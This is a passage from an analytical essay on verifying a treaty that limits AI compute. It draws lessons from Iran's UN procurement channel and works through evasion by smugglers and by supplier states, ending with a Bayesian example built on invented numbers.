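According to German intelligence, Iran also kept trying to buy goods illegally for its missiles throughout 2016. Many machines that make centrifuge parts can also make missile parts, so an unapproved purchase was good evidence of a violation but weaker evidence of a hidden enrichment plant.

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and lost its seat in the working group. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)* pointed out that the United States could no longer block a sale there, and that US sanctions would now apply to much of the trade the channel approved. The working group had reviewed 13 proposals from three states in the six months to mid-2018, according to the United Nations (2018). The next report, reproduced by Iran Watch, records five new proposals, all from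 one state.

Eventually the proposals stopped. The United Nations' *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025) says that the working group had nothing to review in the six months to May 2025, though it met five times, bringing its total to 99 meetings.

In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme* (Nichols, 2025) reports that they again restrict trade in goods with nuclear uses and let states seize banned shipments. China, Russia and Iran reject the move and say that the resolution behind the procurement channel expired on 18 October, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). Under either interpretation, the channel no longer operates.

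The small number of requests doesn't show how well the channel worked. Iran may have needed little, its suppliers may have feared American sanctions, or its buyers may have bought outside the channel.

### An approved route for chips

A similar channel for AI chips would have to handle far more trade. Nvidia alone shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If an average sale covered 1,000 of them, a working group would face about 3,000 proposals a quarter, compared with 52 in nearly eight years for Iran.

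Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by presuming approval for sales within and between member states. Under their draft, the treaty's technical body would have to authorise and track every sale or transfer of an AI chip, and it would normally refuse sales to anyone outside the treaty. Selling or transferring chipmaking machines would require the executive council's unanimous consent, because a country could use them for years after leaving the treaty.

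A workable request might list the chips' serial numbers, the buyer, the payer and the declared data centre. The technical body could approve it automatically if the data centre had room and power for the chips, and inspectors could later visit a random sample of deliveries. These visits matter most, given the lack of checks in Iran.

The channel must also be quick and dependable enough for honest buyers to use it. By the odds formula for suspicious orders, a purchase outside the channel multiplies the odds of cheating by

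chance that a covert buyer avoids the channel ÷ chance that an honest buyer does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of covert buyers avoid the approved channel. If only 1 per cent of honest buyers avoid it, a purchase outside the channel multiplies the odds that the buyer is covert by 90. If delays and sanctions drive away 30 per cent of honest buyers, it multiplies those odds by only 3. A government that lets the channel decay, or blocks it with its own sanctions, also makes avoiding it much weaker evidence of covert buying.

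### How sellers and smugglers would adapt

Much of today's evidence on smuggled chips, such as dealers' advertisements, university tenders and interviews with repairers, exists because reselling the chips is legal in China. If China banned unregistered chips under an agreement, most of this evidence would disappear. Epoch AI could no longer make estimates from dealers' sales, which are half of its method.

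Under a ban, investigators could learn more from each chip they did find. An H100 for sale in Shenzhen today shows only that somebody evaded American law or imported the chip before the controls. If there were a ban, the owner of an unregistered chip would be violating it, and a large number of such chips would raise the question of whether the government had allowed them.

Smugglers would also have less need to cross a border. A country that already holds millions of chips can supply a secret site from its own data centres by reporting working chips as broken or moving them between inspections. Customs records would not show this. The draft treaty proposes that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction, which would at least produce a record to compare with what repair shops see.

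The most dangerous purchases might come before an agreement to limit compute takes effect. In the Supermicro case, the alleged smugglers rushed to beat a deadline in May 2025, and a government expecting a limit would have the same reason to stockpile chips. Scher and colleagues therefore want states to start locating each other's chips before the agreement begins. Sales records from the years before an agreement may be more useful than any collected later.

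### When the supplier cheats

The United States could exceed a limit without smuggling chips. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents would need about 3 per cent of what Nvidia shipped in that quarter of 2025. The government could have Nvidia record the chips as a sale to an American cloud provider that already owns many more. The sale would involve no export licence, no front company and perhaps no unusual payment. Nvidia's location checks would not reassure China if the American government could alter the results.

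Chinese analysts would have to look further up the supply chain. Most American AI chips depend on processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, so customs data and the suppliers' accounts could reveal more parts than the declared chips would require. The comparison would be rough, and it would become less reliable as more of the production moved to the United States.

The draft treaty deals with this by starting the count inside the factory. Inspectors would follow processors and memory through packaging and assembly, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The proposal argues that even classified projects probably got their chips through traceable channels at some point. That is plausible for chips bought before there was a treaty to evade. A government planning to cheat could arrange an unrecorded production run, but it would need accomplices at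 several companies.

China could do the same with Huawei's chips, so neither side could rely on trade records alone, and each would need inspectors in the factories that supply the other.

### Following one suspicious order

Suppose an agreement requires parties to declare all large clusters. A distributor in a third country reports that a new trading company wants 1,250 servers with eight H100s each, or 10,000 chips. Experience suggests that 2 per cent of such reports involve a government's covert project. The table traces the case if every check points towards cheating. All the numbers are invented.

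| Check and result | Chance if the order is covert | Chance if it is innocent | Probability of a covert project afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor reports the order | 60 per cent | Included in the starting figure | 2 per cent |
| Nobody requested approval for the sale | 90 per cent | 5 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Payer has no declared data centre | 70 per cent | 10 per cent | 72 per cent |
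| Government's explanation fails | 80 per cent | 20 per cent | 91 per cent |
| Inspectors find the servers running at an undeclared site | 60 per cent | 1 per cent | 99.8 per cent |

An innocent order can fail the early checks because a clerk forgets to request approval, a parent company pays, or a ministry can't find the right papers in five days. These failures tend to occur together in badly run firms. If the payment evidence only doubled the odds rather than multiplying them by seven, the probability before the inspection would be 75 per cent instead of 91.

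A 91 per cent probability gives a government good grounds to demand an inspection but not to announce a violation. If inspectors then find an empty building, the probability falls only to 81 per cent, because the owner may have moved the servers or the inspectors may have gone to the wrong place. They should record the case as unresolved and keep looking for the serial numbers.

Requiring every check to succeed protects honest parties but lets most cheats through. The chance that a covert order produces all five results is

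0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 18 per cent.

A government that wanted 100,000 chips would need ten such orders. If the checks on each order were independent of those on the others, inspectors would have an 86 per cent chance of confirming at least one. The chance is probably lower, because the same deception may work on all ten. If inspectors demanded an inspection whatever the payment records showed, they would confirm 26 per cent of covert orders instead of 18, but they would also visit more innocent sites.

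Even a successful inspection would show only that 10,000 undeclared chips were running at a certain address. That would violate the duty to declare them, but it would violate the ceiling only if they pushed the party's total above it. Inspectors would also have to decide whether the government was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments and cloud companies to report violations on their own territory or equipment. If the government had reported the site before the challenge, a private smuggler would be more likely to be responsible. The government would be under much more suspicion if it had supplied the site's electricity for a year without reporting it.
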